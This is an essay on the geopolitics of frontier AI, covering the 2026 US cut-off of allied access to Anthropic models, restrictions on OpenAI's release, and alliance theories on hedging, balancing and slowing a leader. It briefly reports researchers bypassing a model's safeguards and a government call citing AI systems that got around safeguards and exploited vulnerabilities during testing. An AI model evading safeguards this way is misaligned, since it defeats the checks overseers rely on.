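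The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending such controls to AI models unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

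The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The administration held that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

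On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic says the organisations whose access it restored were American. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

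In return, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

During the same weeks, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to around 20 companies on 26 June (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It called the restriction a "short-term step" and objected to making it the long-term default.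 By 8 July the White House had cleared a general release for the following day (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its limits voluntary, whereas Anthropic had no choice. President Trump's executive order on early government access, issued the same month, also described a voluntary system. But a company that had just seen the US government shut down a competitor's models might not feel free to refuse.

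### Revocable access or a short security measure?

Winter-Levy and colleagues see the events of June as a reminder that much of the world's access to frontier AI depends on the "whims" of the US government. They expect harsher restrictions if progress speeds up, because national security agencies will want to limit models whose cyber and military abilities far exceed those of Mythos.

How the order came about supports them. The government worked with Anthropic on the foreign expansion, then ten days later ordered the company to stop foreigners from using its newest models. It did not have to give reasons, consult other agencies or warn its allies. When it began to restore Mythos 5, American organisations got it back first. But the cut-off was narrower than some accounts suggest. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, apparently including the older Mythos Preview that the foreign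 partners had just received.

The other reading is that Washington's order was a brief security measure. The government withdrew it after Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The reported conditions all concerned security, and none required anything of an allied government. Like the Anthropic shutdown, the limits on GPT-5.6 affected Americans as well as foreigners, which fits a government worried about cyberattacks much better than one seeking concessions from its allies.

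The two readings are compatible, because one concerns what Washington can do and the other why it acted. After June, allies can be confident that the US government can end their access within hours and believes it has the legal authority to do so. The evidence about its motives is less certain but favours the security explanation. A hospital or power company that loses a model it relies on needs a substitute whatever the government's motive.

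A security motive is also only partly reassuring, because even a well-intentioned government will have more reasons to withhold models as they become more capable. Allies could therefore lose access more often even if American intentions never change. The White House's September request about British testers followed the same pattern. These short interruptions suggest that Washington does not currently want to exclude its allies for long, but also that allies should expect more interruptions.

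The June shutdown is much weaker evidence of how a dominant United States would behave. Washington did not break a promise, because it had not promised its allies access. The shutdown also hurt American businesses, which may have helped end it quickly. Given the power shift problem, that harm could matter much less to a government with a decisive lead.

Washington could still make a promise of access more believable without giving up its ability to respond to a real threat. Congress could require written reasons for a cut-off, a review by several agencies, and a time limit, and it could require that allied users regain access at the same time as comparable American users. Anthropic, which accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, has asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A later Congress could repeal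 such rules, and a president might find a way around them. But either would take time and attract attention, and in the meantime allies could switch to other models or withhold their next shipment of equipment.

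## When does theory predict hedging, bandwagoning or balancing?

An ally that doubts American promises can respond in several ways. *Balancing* means building up strength, alone or with others, to offset the stronger state. *Bandwagoning* means aligning with the stronger state, for safety or for a share of its gains. *Hedging* means cooperating with the leader while taking precautions against its later conduct. Political scientists have argued for decades about when states do each of these, mostly with rival armies in mind. Their theories need care when applied to American allies, because one policy can fit two of these labels. When Japan joined Pax Silica, it both balanced against China and bandwagoned with the United States.

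### Fear or appetite?

Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats, and that the strongest state is not always the most threatening one. In his theory, how threatening a state is depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. He surveyed alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and found that threatened states usually balanced. According to the summary of his theory in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994), threatened states are more likely to give in if they are weak, have no credible allies, or face a war that is nearly over.

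On this theory, American allies have had little reason to balance against the United States, because most are far away and have long believed it meant them no harm. A lead in AI would add to its power and its ability to attack, but allies' view of its intentions could change faster than either. Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, argues that Washington now tries to gain more than its partner from every deal, with allies as well as rivals. He expects weaker states to put up with this if they depend heavily on the American market or need protection from something worse. In July 2025, for example, EU leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal in the hope of keeping American support for Ukraine. Walt expects the strategy to fail in the long run, because a world with several great powers gives allies alternatives.

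Schweller thinks Walt's original evidence was bound to favour balancing. Walt counted a state as bandwagoning only if it aligned with the source of a threat, and he studied only states that faced a threat. He therefore missed states that joined the stronger side because they wanted something. In 1806, for example, Napoleon won over Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states by enlarging them with land from their tiny neighbours.

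In Schweller's own theory, a state's behaviour depends on the most it would pay to gain something new (x) and the most it would pay to defend what it has (y):

interest = x − y

A state with a strongly negative score is satisfied, so it balances against challengers or leaves that to others. A state with a positive score joins a rising power for a share of the spoils. States that would sacrifice little for either tend to appease, keep their distance, or follow whatever looks like the "wave of the future". After Germany's victories in spring 1940, the slogan in Japan was "Don't miss the bus".

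Most American allies are rich and fairly satisfied, so they have little interest in spoils. But states can gain from AI without taking anything from a neighbour, and a government that fears missing out may behave much like Schweller's wave-of-the-future states. States can also join a group to gain access to what it offers. Turkey, for example, declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945 because the Allies would otherwise have excluded it from the conference that organised the United Nations. Forethought's advice to help the United States in return for access to frontier AI is a plan for this kind of bandwagoning.

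Schweller's history also shows risks for both a strong state and those that join it. States that are forced to join tend to leave at the first opportunity. Napoleon repeatedly attacked countries that were willing to side with him, and so created the coalition that defeated him. Italy joined Germany in 1940 expecting easy gains, but was on the weaker side once the United States entered the war.

### Standing aside, waiting and insuring

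Besides balancing or bandwagoning, a state can stay out. *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) found that many common claims about threatened states fail when modeled formally. In its model of alignment, states have no general tendency to balance. A state that joins the stronger side is more likely to win, but must then divide the gains with a much stronger partner.

Suppose two sides are competing for a prize worth 100, and a state can join either side or stand aside. With the stronger side, it would have an 80% chance of winning and would get 30 if it won. With the weaker side, it would have a 50% chance of winning and would get 50. These choices are worth 24 and 25 on average. If the state would lose 6 by taking part, they are worth only 18 and 19, so it does best by standing aside if the winner would leave a bystander with 20. Small changes in these numbers could make any of the three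 choices best, so it is hard to predict alignment from power alone. An ally that helps the United States win its race with China could likewise get a smaller share, because success would leave it bargaining with a stronger partner.

In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Savic and Shirkey (2017) attribute all balancing to the commitment problem. Balancing is expensive for the state that does it and unpleasant for its target, so both would prefer a deal in which the rising state limited itself. States balance only when the rising state cannot commit to such a deal. The book is about military balancing, but the argument should also apply to an ally that builds its own data centres because it cannot rely on American ones.

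In their models, states are more likely to bandwagon if they are isolated from potential partners, share no strong international organisation with them, or depend economically on the rising state and have no substitute. An ally whose hospitals and banks can run only on American AI has this kind of economic dependence. Uncertainty about how strong the rising state will become also causes more trouble than uncertainty about what it wants. A government that knows its rival's strength can at least plan a response of the right size, but allies do not know how large the American lead in AI will be.

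Savic and Shirkey also find that a threat to balance is less likely to deter a state that wants a new capability for its own sake than one that mainly wants power over others. The United States expects AI to produce wealth and medicines as well as power, so it would probably keep developing it even if its allies built their own models.

Governments hedge when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high and no immediate threat forces them to choose a side, according to Cheng-Chwee Kuik's *The Essence of Hedging* (2008). Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise with policies meant to offset one another. They traded with China and drew it into regional diplomacy to profit if relations stayed good, and kept up defence ties with other powers in case relations worsened. Kuik argues that how a government hedges depends largely on what it needs to do to justify its rule at home.

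### Can allies balance without weapons?

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul separately argued that other powers had begun *soft balancing*, which meant using international institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to frustrate American policy without challenging the United States militarily. Turkey, for instance, refused to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory.

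Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that ordinary motives explained such behaviour at least as well as soft balancing did. Governments sell weapons to make money, and they oppose wars that they think unwise or that their voters dislike. To show soft balancing, a scholar would need evidence that governments acted because of American power itself.

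Britain's refusal to support the American war against Iran could have been balancing or a response to public opinion. Preble's *Some Thoughts about Power* gives the refusal as an example of allies resisting pressure, but it also reports that 66% of people in Britain opposed the war and only 5% wanted to join the attacks, so a prime minister with no interest in the balance of power might have refused too. Similarly, the EU's proposal to let public buyers of AI consider more than price could be soft balancing or ordinary industrial policy.

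*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found few of the binding duties we would expect if allies were using regulation to restrain American AI companies. Only 22% of the relevant provisions in the jurisdictions it studied were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally required a developer to evaluate its model. Most of the bodies that do evaluate models have no power to act on what they find. These governments have mainly built ways to observe AI companies, which may be useful later but do little to offset American power now.

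In *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), Joshua Shifrinson argues that a rising state supports a declining one that can help it against other great powers, and preys on one that cannot. It preys more aggressively if the declining state is militarily weak. American support for Britain after 1945 is one of his main cases of support. But in those years Congress cut Britain off from atomic research, so a leader that wants an ally to stay strong may still withhold the technology behind its own lead.

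In Shifrinson's theory, today's U.S. allies are safest while the United States needs them against China. If AI let the United States deal with China alone, Washington would lose its main reason to support its allies.

### How much distrust justifies a hedge?

A simple calculation shows how these responses relate. Suppose an ally that relies entirely on American AI gets 10 if its access continues and 2 if Washington cuts it off. If the ally pays 1 for a backup, it gets 9 with continued access and 5 after a cut-off. If it builds its own system with other allies, it gets 6 in either case. Let q be the chance of a cut-off. The average payoffs are:

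- relying on the leader: 10 − 8q
- hedging: 9 − 4q
- building an allied system: 6

The ally should rely on the leader if q is below 25%, build an allied system if q is above 75%, and hedge in between. So hedging is sensible over a wide range of beliefs about the United States.

This range depends on how much the ally's backup is worth after a cut-off. If it is worth 7 instead of 5, hedging is the best choice once q is above about 17%, and building an allied system is never worthwhile. If it is worth only 3, hedging is no longer worthwhile, and the ally should rely on the leader when q is below 50% and build an allied system when q is higher.

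The leader's expected conduct determines q, but the leader can also punish hedging. If Washington denied hedgers its newest chips, lowering their payoff by a further 2, hedging would never be the best choice. Allies that thought a cut-off unlikely would move closer to the United States, and those that put the chance above 50% would leave. An exclusivity rule for Pax Silica could therefore drive away the allies Washington was most worried about losing.

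An ally may be able to lower q, the chance of a cut-off, by deferring to the leader. If deference reduced q from 60% to 20%, relying on the leader would be worth 8.4 instead of 5.2. This is bandwagoning for safety, and it works only if the leader treats deferential allies better. Walt gives examples of foreign leaders who flattered President Trump and got gentler treatment, "at least for the moment".

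Building an allied system is worth 6 only if others take part. An ally that had to build alone might get 3, and would then do better to hedge however much it distrusted the leader. A backup also has to be ready before the cut-off. An ally that pays for one that arrives too late gets 1, less than if it had done nothing. When the shift is fast, the ally has to rely on what it already has, such as an open model it can download or a product that the leader needs.

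Combining the calculation with the theories gives these predictions:

| Alternatives | Leader's expected conduct | Speed of the shift | Other allies | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Restrained | Slow or fast | Together or apart | Light hedging, with several suppliers |
| Good | Exploitative | Slow | Together | Balancing through shared systems |
| Good | Exploitative | Slow or fast | Apart | Heavy hedging |
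| Good | Exploitative | Fast | Together | Joint bargaining with existing chokepoints |
| Poor | Restrained | Slow or fast | Together or apart | Bandwagoning for reward |
| Poor | Exploitative | Slow | Together | Hedging while the allies build an alternative |
| Poor | Exploitative | Fast | Apart | Bandwagoning for safety |

"Exploitative" describes only how the ally expects the leader to behave. An ally might act on a mistaken fear, or trust a leader that later exploits it. The table also gives each variable only two values, although most allies will fall somewhere in between.

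### Where the theories disagree

If an American company released a model far ahead of any other and Washington behaved as before, Schweller's theory suggests that allies would move closer, because the stronger side has more to offer. Walt's original theory suggests that they would become slightly more wary, because a state's ability to attack is part of the threat it poses. If Washington instead became harsher while its lead stayed the same, Walt's theory would predict more balancing, at least from allies with good partners. Schweller's would predict little change as long as the rewards continued.

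The theories also differ about why allies fail to act together. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, emphasise the temptation to leave the burden to someone else. European powers tied themselves to reckless allies before 1914, but in the 1930s each hoped that others would stop Germany. Savic and Shirkey think the temptation to postpone was stronger. Britain and France both saw the danger, but they hoped to be better armed in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938.

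These explanations call for different remedies. If each ally is waiting for the others to pay, Leicht's proposal for deposits that members forfeit by leaving should help. If each ally expects chips to be cheaper or the danger to be clearer next year, the allies need a deadline or better information, and a deposit may just give them another reason to postpone joining.

Kuik's emphasis on domestic politics suggests that two allies in the same row of the table may respond differently. A government whose voters resent American pressure may pay for a national AI system that is not worth its cost, while another may avoid even a cheap backup because it has promised its voters good relations with Washington.

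### Carnegie's four scenarios

The Carnegie article by Winter-Levy and colleagues bases its advice on two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium. In Chokepoint World, its scenario of fast progress and a large premium, the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict its best models. The article advises countries to find a place in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

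Alignment theory leads to the same conclusion for countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, which already have something the leader needs. It predicts bandwagoning for an ally without a chokepoint, because that ally has poor alternatives and little time to improve them.

In a Tiered Access world, progress is slower, the premium is large, and Washington sorts countries by how much it trusts them. Allies would compete for a place in the top tier, much as German princes competed for Napoleon's favour. But they would also have time to build something together, so we should expect more hedging than in Chokepoint World.

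Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage both fit worlds with a small premium, with fast progress in the first and slow progress in the second. Washington has less to withhold in either world, and allies can hedge by keeping a backup without giving up much. Their success would depend more on how quickly their own firms and public services changed, and Leicht and Ball think allies can win that contest.

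Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes similar predictions. If the great powers treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, other countries will have to choose a patron. If they treat it more like oil, a country with something to sell can deal with both. Leicht thought the hardest case would be if the United States restricted its models while China spread its own cheaply. A country might then choose the cheaper Chinese systems and later find that it needed the American ones for its security. The events of 2026 look more like this third case than either of the first two.

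Carnegie's scenarios leave out two of the four variables in the table. They treat American restrictions mainly as a result of the technology, so no scenario is devoted to a leader with a large lead and a habit of restraint. They also include little about whether allies act together, although that determines whether many of them have a good alternative. They do show that an ally's alternatives can get worse without anyone intending it, because the best models improve faster than the cheap ones.

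*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further, assuming that access to AI capabilities will overwhelmingly determine which countries prevail and that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most AI research. If both assumptions hold, the speed of the shift would soon matter more than the other three variables, and few allies would have time to develop new options.

The frontier premium is much larger for cyberdefence than for office work, so a single ally can be in Chokepoint World for the first and in Adopt for Advantage for the second. It would make sense for that ally to stay close to Washington on cyberdefence and buy freely for office work, and an observer would probably call this hedging.

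### What governments are doing

Kazakhstan, which is not an American ally, is the clearest recent case of hedging. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Associated Press story *'Everyone is hedging.'* (Fortune, 2026). It has attracted an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chipmaker Nvidia, and local officials reported a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025.

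According to Fortune, the State Department has since warned that it will not trust members that play a substantial part in groups with a rival vision for AI. If Washington acts on this warning, Kazakhstan will face the penalty for hedging described above. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court other countries, while Washington already has a network of allies. That gives power to "swing countries" that might go either way. By the same reasoning, an ally such as Japan gets less from being courted, because neither side expects it to switch.

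*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes three practices in South Korea, Singapore and India: delaying and hedging, aligning selectively, and mediating between rival sets of rules. Nobody can fully inspect how an advanced AI model works, so governments have to rely on audits and certificates. Countries that design these procedures can gain influence without building the best models. Tran does not assume that the three governments planned this. The practices suit their positions, but that is weaker evidence of planning than a record of ministers choosing them for that reason.

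The responses of Japan, Canada and the EU to the June 2026 cut-off are harder to interpret. The EU joined Pax Silica that month while also offering public money for its own computing centres. Japan is developing its Noetra project, but it joined Pax Silica in December 2025, so its membership cannot be a response to the cut-off.

According to Preble, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, won an election by running against American condescension. But Walt recounts that Carney apologised after an Ontario television advertisement against tariffs angered President Trump. Both events also came before the cut-off. All three governments combine cooperation with some protection, and there is little sign that the events of June made any of them change policy.

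Collective action is less advanced. Chatham House reports that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate on AI, but British leadership of such an effort is so far mainly something Chatham House recommends. In November, the columnist Gideon Rachman was sceptical of the middle powers project in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private companies rather than states are writing the rules of AI. If so, a coalition of governments might win concessions from Washington and still have to negotiate with Anthropic or Google.

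Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas they studied, which include assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. Governments that already regulate the same things could align their rules more easily than governments starting from nothing. But common rules on incidents would not provide a substitute for American models.

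### Why so much hedging settles so little

Nearly every theory can explain what these governments are doing. In Walt's account, allies hedge because the American threat is real but moderate. In Schweller's, a state may join the stronger side for profit and use some of its gains to protect itself from that partner. Savic and Shirkey could regard hedging as postponed balancing, and Kuik could regard it as insurance shaped by domestic politics. Brooks and Wohlforth would probably ask whether it is more than ordinary buying of technology.

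Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible, and an ally has an 80% chance of hedging under one and a 70% chance under the other. If the ally hedges, the odds move only from 50–50 to about 53–47. If the ally instead does something that has a 60% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, the odds move to about 86–14.

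Allies' choices would provide better evidence if Washington sent the draft letter that bars Pax Silica members from rival groups, because allies could no longer give the answer that fits every theory. Members that stayed for fear of losing protection should be those with the most dangerous neighbours, such as South Korea, while members that stayed for reward should be those with the most to gain from American chips and models, wherever they are. If the members that left were mainly those whose voters most disliked the United States, domestic politics would deserve more weight than either fear or reward.

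## When would allies press a friendly leader to slow down?

Hedging protects an ally against what the leader might do with its power, but it doesn't slow the growth of that power. *Preventive pressure* is the use of non-military steps to slow or shape the leader's rise before it is complete. For example, an ally might limit its sales of chipmaking equipment, or close its market to companies that let AI systems improve themselves without supervision.

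The same step can also be ordinary bargaining. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines until Dutch hospitals got their AI models back, it would be bargaining, and it would resume sales once access was restored. If it withheld them to limit how many chips the United States had, no offer of access would persuade it to resume sales. A bargaining threat works best when the ally never has to carry it out, whereas preventive pressure usually works only if the ally follows through and accepts the losses, perhaps for years. Preventive pressure is also narrower than soft balancing, which may aim only to frustrate a single policy.

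### Limited pressure in place of war

In simple models of war, a declining state can choose only between a deal and a war. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) adds a third option, low-level operations that weaken the rising state. He finds that when a rising power makes a peaceful bargain impossible, hassling it can prevent a preventive war and leave the states involved better off.

The earlier example of two states sharing benefits worth 10 shows how this could work. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7. The declining state can get 5.6 by fighting now and at most 4.96 by waiting, so it fights. Suppose the declining state can instead carry out sabotage that lowers each state's payoff by 0.5 and holds the rising state's later chance of winning to 0.5. The rising state could then secure only 4 later, so waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 0.5 = 5.9 to the declining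 state. Even if the rising state has to concede all of that, it keeps 3.1, compared with 2.4 from a war.

Schram's cases are Israel's Operation Outside the Box in 2007, which destroyed a Syrian nuclear reactor, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014. The Iraq and Ukraine cases ended in full-scale invasions, so hassling may have only postponed those wars.

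*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) makes a similar argument about trade, showing that sanctions can smooth a shift in power that would otherwise lead to war. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, sanctions in the paper's model hurt both economies but move military power towards the country that imposes them. Weak sanctions do not change the balance enough to matter. Very severe ones can make the target arm faster, or attack before the sanctions take effect. Sanctions in between make war much less likely.

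One case is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran depended on Western weapons, and the sanctions forced it to use poor replacement parts. By the end of the war, only 12 of its 500 helicopters worked, and it had received only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered. Combat must account for some of the losses, so these figures overstate the effect of the sanctions. But on this view, judging sanctions only by the concessions they win misses cases where the aim was to keep the target weak.

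*Hassling* also has risks. Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* considers a rising state that does not know how well its rival can hassle it, and so cannot tell how fast it can safely grow. Schram finds that a rival with better means of hassling can provoke the rising state into responses that lead to worse outcomes. An AI leader that feared allied pressure might likewise rush its research, hide it, or pay for substitutes for allied equipment before it needed them.

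*Hassling as Money Burning* offers a different explanation of why such conflicts help. If minor fighting would continue even after a big war, the winner would gain less, so the declining state has less reason to start such a war. This mechanism would do little to help allies, because using it would make their own independence less attractive.

### What a slowdown has to change

The earlier bargain between an ally and an AI leader failed because the leader could secure 4 of the 10 today but 8 from next period. The leader's best credible offer was worth 2.8 to the ally, which could get 3 by leaving. If pressure limited the leader to 7 from next period, the best offer would rise to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The ally could then give up as much as 0.7 to apply that pressure and still do at least as well as by leaving. In general, pressure is worthwhile when it leaves the ally enough to restore a deal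 and the ally gives up less to apply it than it would otherwise lose.

A slowdown can also shrink the benefits available to share. If it cut what the leader could secure alone from 8 to 7 but also cut the benefits still to come from 10 to 9, the most the leader could credibly leave for the ally would still be 2. The ally would have given something up to apply the pressure and gained nothing. It gains only if the pressure reduces what the leader can take alone by more than it reduces what AI can produce. Moving some American processors to allied countries reduces what the leader can take without greatly reducing what AI can produce, while a general halt to AI reduces both.

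Delay alone does not restore the deal either. Suppose the ally holds the leader at 4 for one more period, after which the leader jumps to 8. The ally gets better terms for that period, but then it faces the same choice between 3 and 2.8, and leaves.

An ally can accept a gradual rise more easily than a sudden one. Suppose pressure makes the leader go from 4 to 6 and then to 8, and what the ally could secure alone falls from 3 to 2.5 after the first step. The ally will then accept 2.8 in the middle period, so today's offer can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52. McCormack and Pascoe's sanctions work by turning a jump into steps like these. Delaying the jump without breaking it into steps can still help an ally that uses the extra time to build something lasting.

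### Why force is implausible

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. They think the probability is low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on such AI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

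Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the version published by RAND, an American research organisation:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

Allies could not stop American AI by attacking it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by another RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Japan or Germany would have far less chance of doing so. The essay adds that intelligence on a rival's progress would be unreliable, and that governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. An attack would also turn an ally's protector into its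 enemy, so an ally would lose more by attacking than most rivals would.

Preventive action is most likely when governments expect AI to bring explosive growth, decisive military superiority and a lasting first-mover advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, states have time to catch up. An allied government that expects a sudden and permanent shift should therefore be more interested in slowing the leader than one that expects AI to spread like earlier technologies.

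Burdette and Demelash also define conflict broadly enough to include excessive demands by a rival that has become stronger. Canada could expect such demands from the United States even if it is sure that the United States will not attack. If it expects neither, it has little reason to give anything up to slow the United States down.

The finding about monopolies also suggests that the United States may be more likely to put preventive pressure on an allied AI project than its allies are to put such pressure on an American one. Leicht's proposed coercion shield, which would respond to an American ban on chip sales, is a precaution against such pressure from the United States.

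### What could slow American AI?

Limits on exports of chipmaking equipment directly affect the speed of AI development, because frontier models need so many processors. But halting sales would only slow the growth of American computing power, and it would not limit research on algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that better algorithms and data rapidly improve what developers can do with the same amount of computing.

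The American and Dutch controls on sales to China give some idea of what equipment limits can achieve. In 2026, more than three years after the first controls, Chinese companies were still releasing models close to the best American ones. They might have been further along without the controls, so the controls may still have slowed them. But allies who tried similar controls against the United States would be dealing with a richer country that already has the chips.

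Refusing to host data centres achieves little when companies can build elsewhere, but an ally could do more by setting conditions on how they use a site. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would begin by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. A host country could allow chips only to run existing models, so that its hospitals and businesses got their AI while the site contributed little to the next model. The company could still train models at home, but the site would free up fewer of its American chips for training than it might seem, because foreign customers would need the capacity anyway.

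Allies could also restrict access to their markets, though this is a blunter tool. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm, stop AI systems from improving themselves, and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Exclusion would deprive a company of revenue it could have invested. But AI companies are short of processors, so a company that lost its European customers could use the processors that had served them for research, and might even release its next model sooner.

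Safety law seems better at changing the form of the leader's rise than its speed. A company that has to test a model thoroughly before selling it in Europe will probably use the results elsewhere too. But a law about sales does not apply to models that a company uses only in its own laboratories. If those models are doing much of the company's AI research, the law does not cover the work that could produce the most sudden shift in power.

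Competition authorities could block mergers or exclusive contracts that put control of AI in fewer American hands. Blocking them would affect who held power more than how fast that power grew, and companies facing stronger competition might hurry more.

All these tools also create a free-rider problem, because every ally benefits from a slower leader whether or not it helped. Bargaining for access avoids this because a country can keep the access it wins. Suppose a slowdown is worth 5 to each of ten allies, including the Netherlands, which would lose 20 by limiting exports. The allies would gain 50 in total from the slowdown, but the Netherlands would end up 15 worse off unless the others paid it. Washington could also pay the Netherlands not to limit exports.

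### Coalitions to halt superintelligence

Some proposals would deal with this by binding many countries at once, on the view that a single ally can do little alone. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and are largely unable to make a superpower stop by themselves. They can ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If each of these three outcomes had an independent 70% chance, the wager would succeed only about a third of the time. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the winner treated it badly.

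The researchers who made the wager argument have also designed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider's research crossed agreed red lines, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The researchers hope each superpower would eventually see that it could isolate the other by joining.

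The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together easily pass the first threshold, but they have less than 10% of the world's people. They would need India or several other large countries to join, many of which have less to trade with AI companies and different reasons to worry about American power.

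Timing is a greater difficulty, because a superpower that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive lead. The treaty's designers concede this, and partly for this reason they include the right of self-defence. But a threat of force by middle powers would have all the weaknesses described above. The designers also concede that their first version does not solve the problem of Washington offering members separate deals, and they suggest very heavy penalties for leaving.

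Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead want the United States and China to lead an agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more processing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are worth about $500,000 in total. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a deal, and that the United States would give up its lead under it.

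That plan would remove most of the power shift that allies fear, as well as the danger of losing control of AI. But the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, so allies would depend on two superpowers instead of one. The plan allows for other members with particular leverage over AI development, and the Netherlands would have a good claim to a seat.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues elsewhere that an agreement could work even if some countries didn't join, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. America's allies control much of the chipmaking equipment and manufacturing, but American companies design most of the AI chips and run the largest cloud services. A coalition without the United States could slow AI development, but stopping it would be much harder.

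### What allies have tried

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Finland and Norway led the effort, and the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards during testing and exploited vulnerabilities. Testing and oversight would shape American AI more than slow it, though a strict test could delay a release.

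President Trump responded at the United Nations the next day that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, Associated Press, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He compared people who warn about AI with those who warn about climate change. In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) opened by supporting AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all", and praised AI's contribution to economic growth. Governments that want more access as well as more safety are unlikely to insist on a long pause.

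Economic threats have had more effect, but in disputes over other issues. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. France urged the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument, a law that lets it restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policies. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general. Share prices had also fallen, so it is hard to tell how much the European threat mattered. Six months earlier, EU leaders had accepted a one-sided trade deal without carrying out their threats to retaliate.

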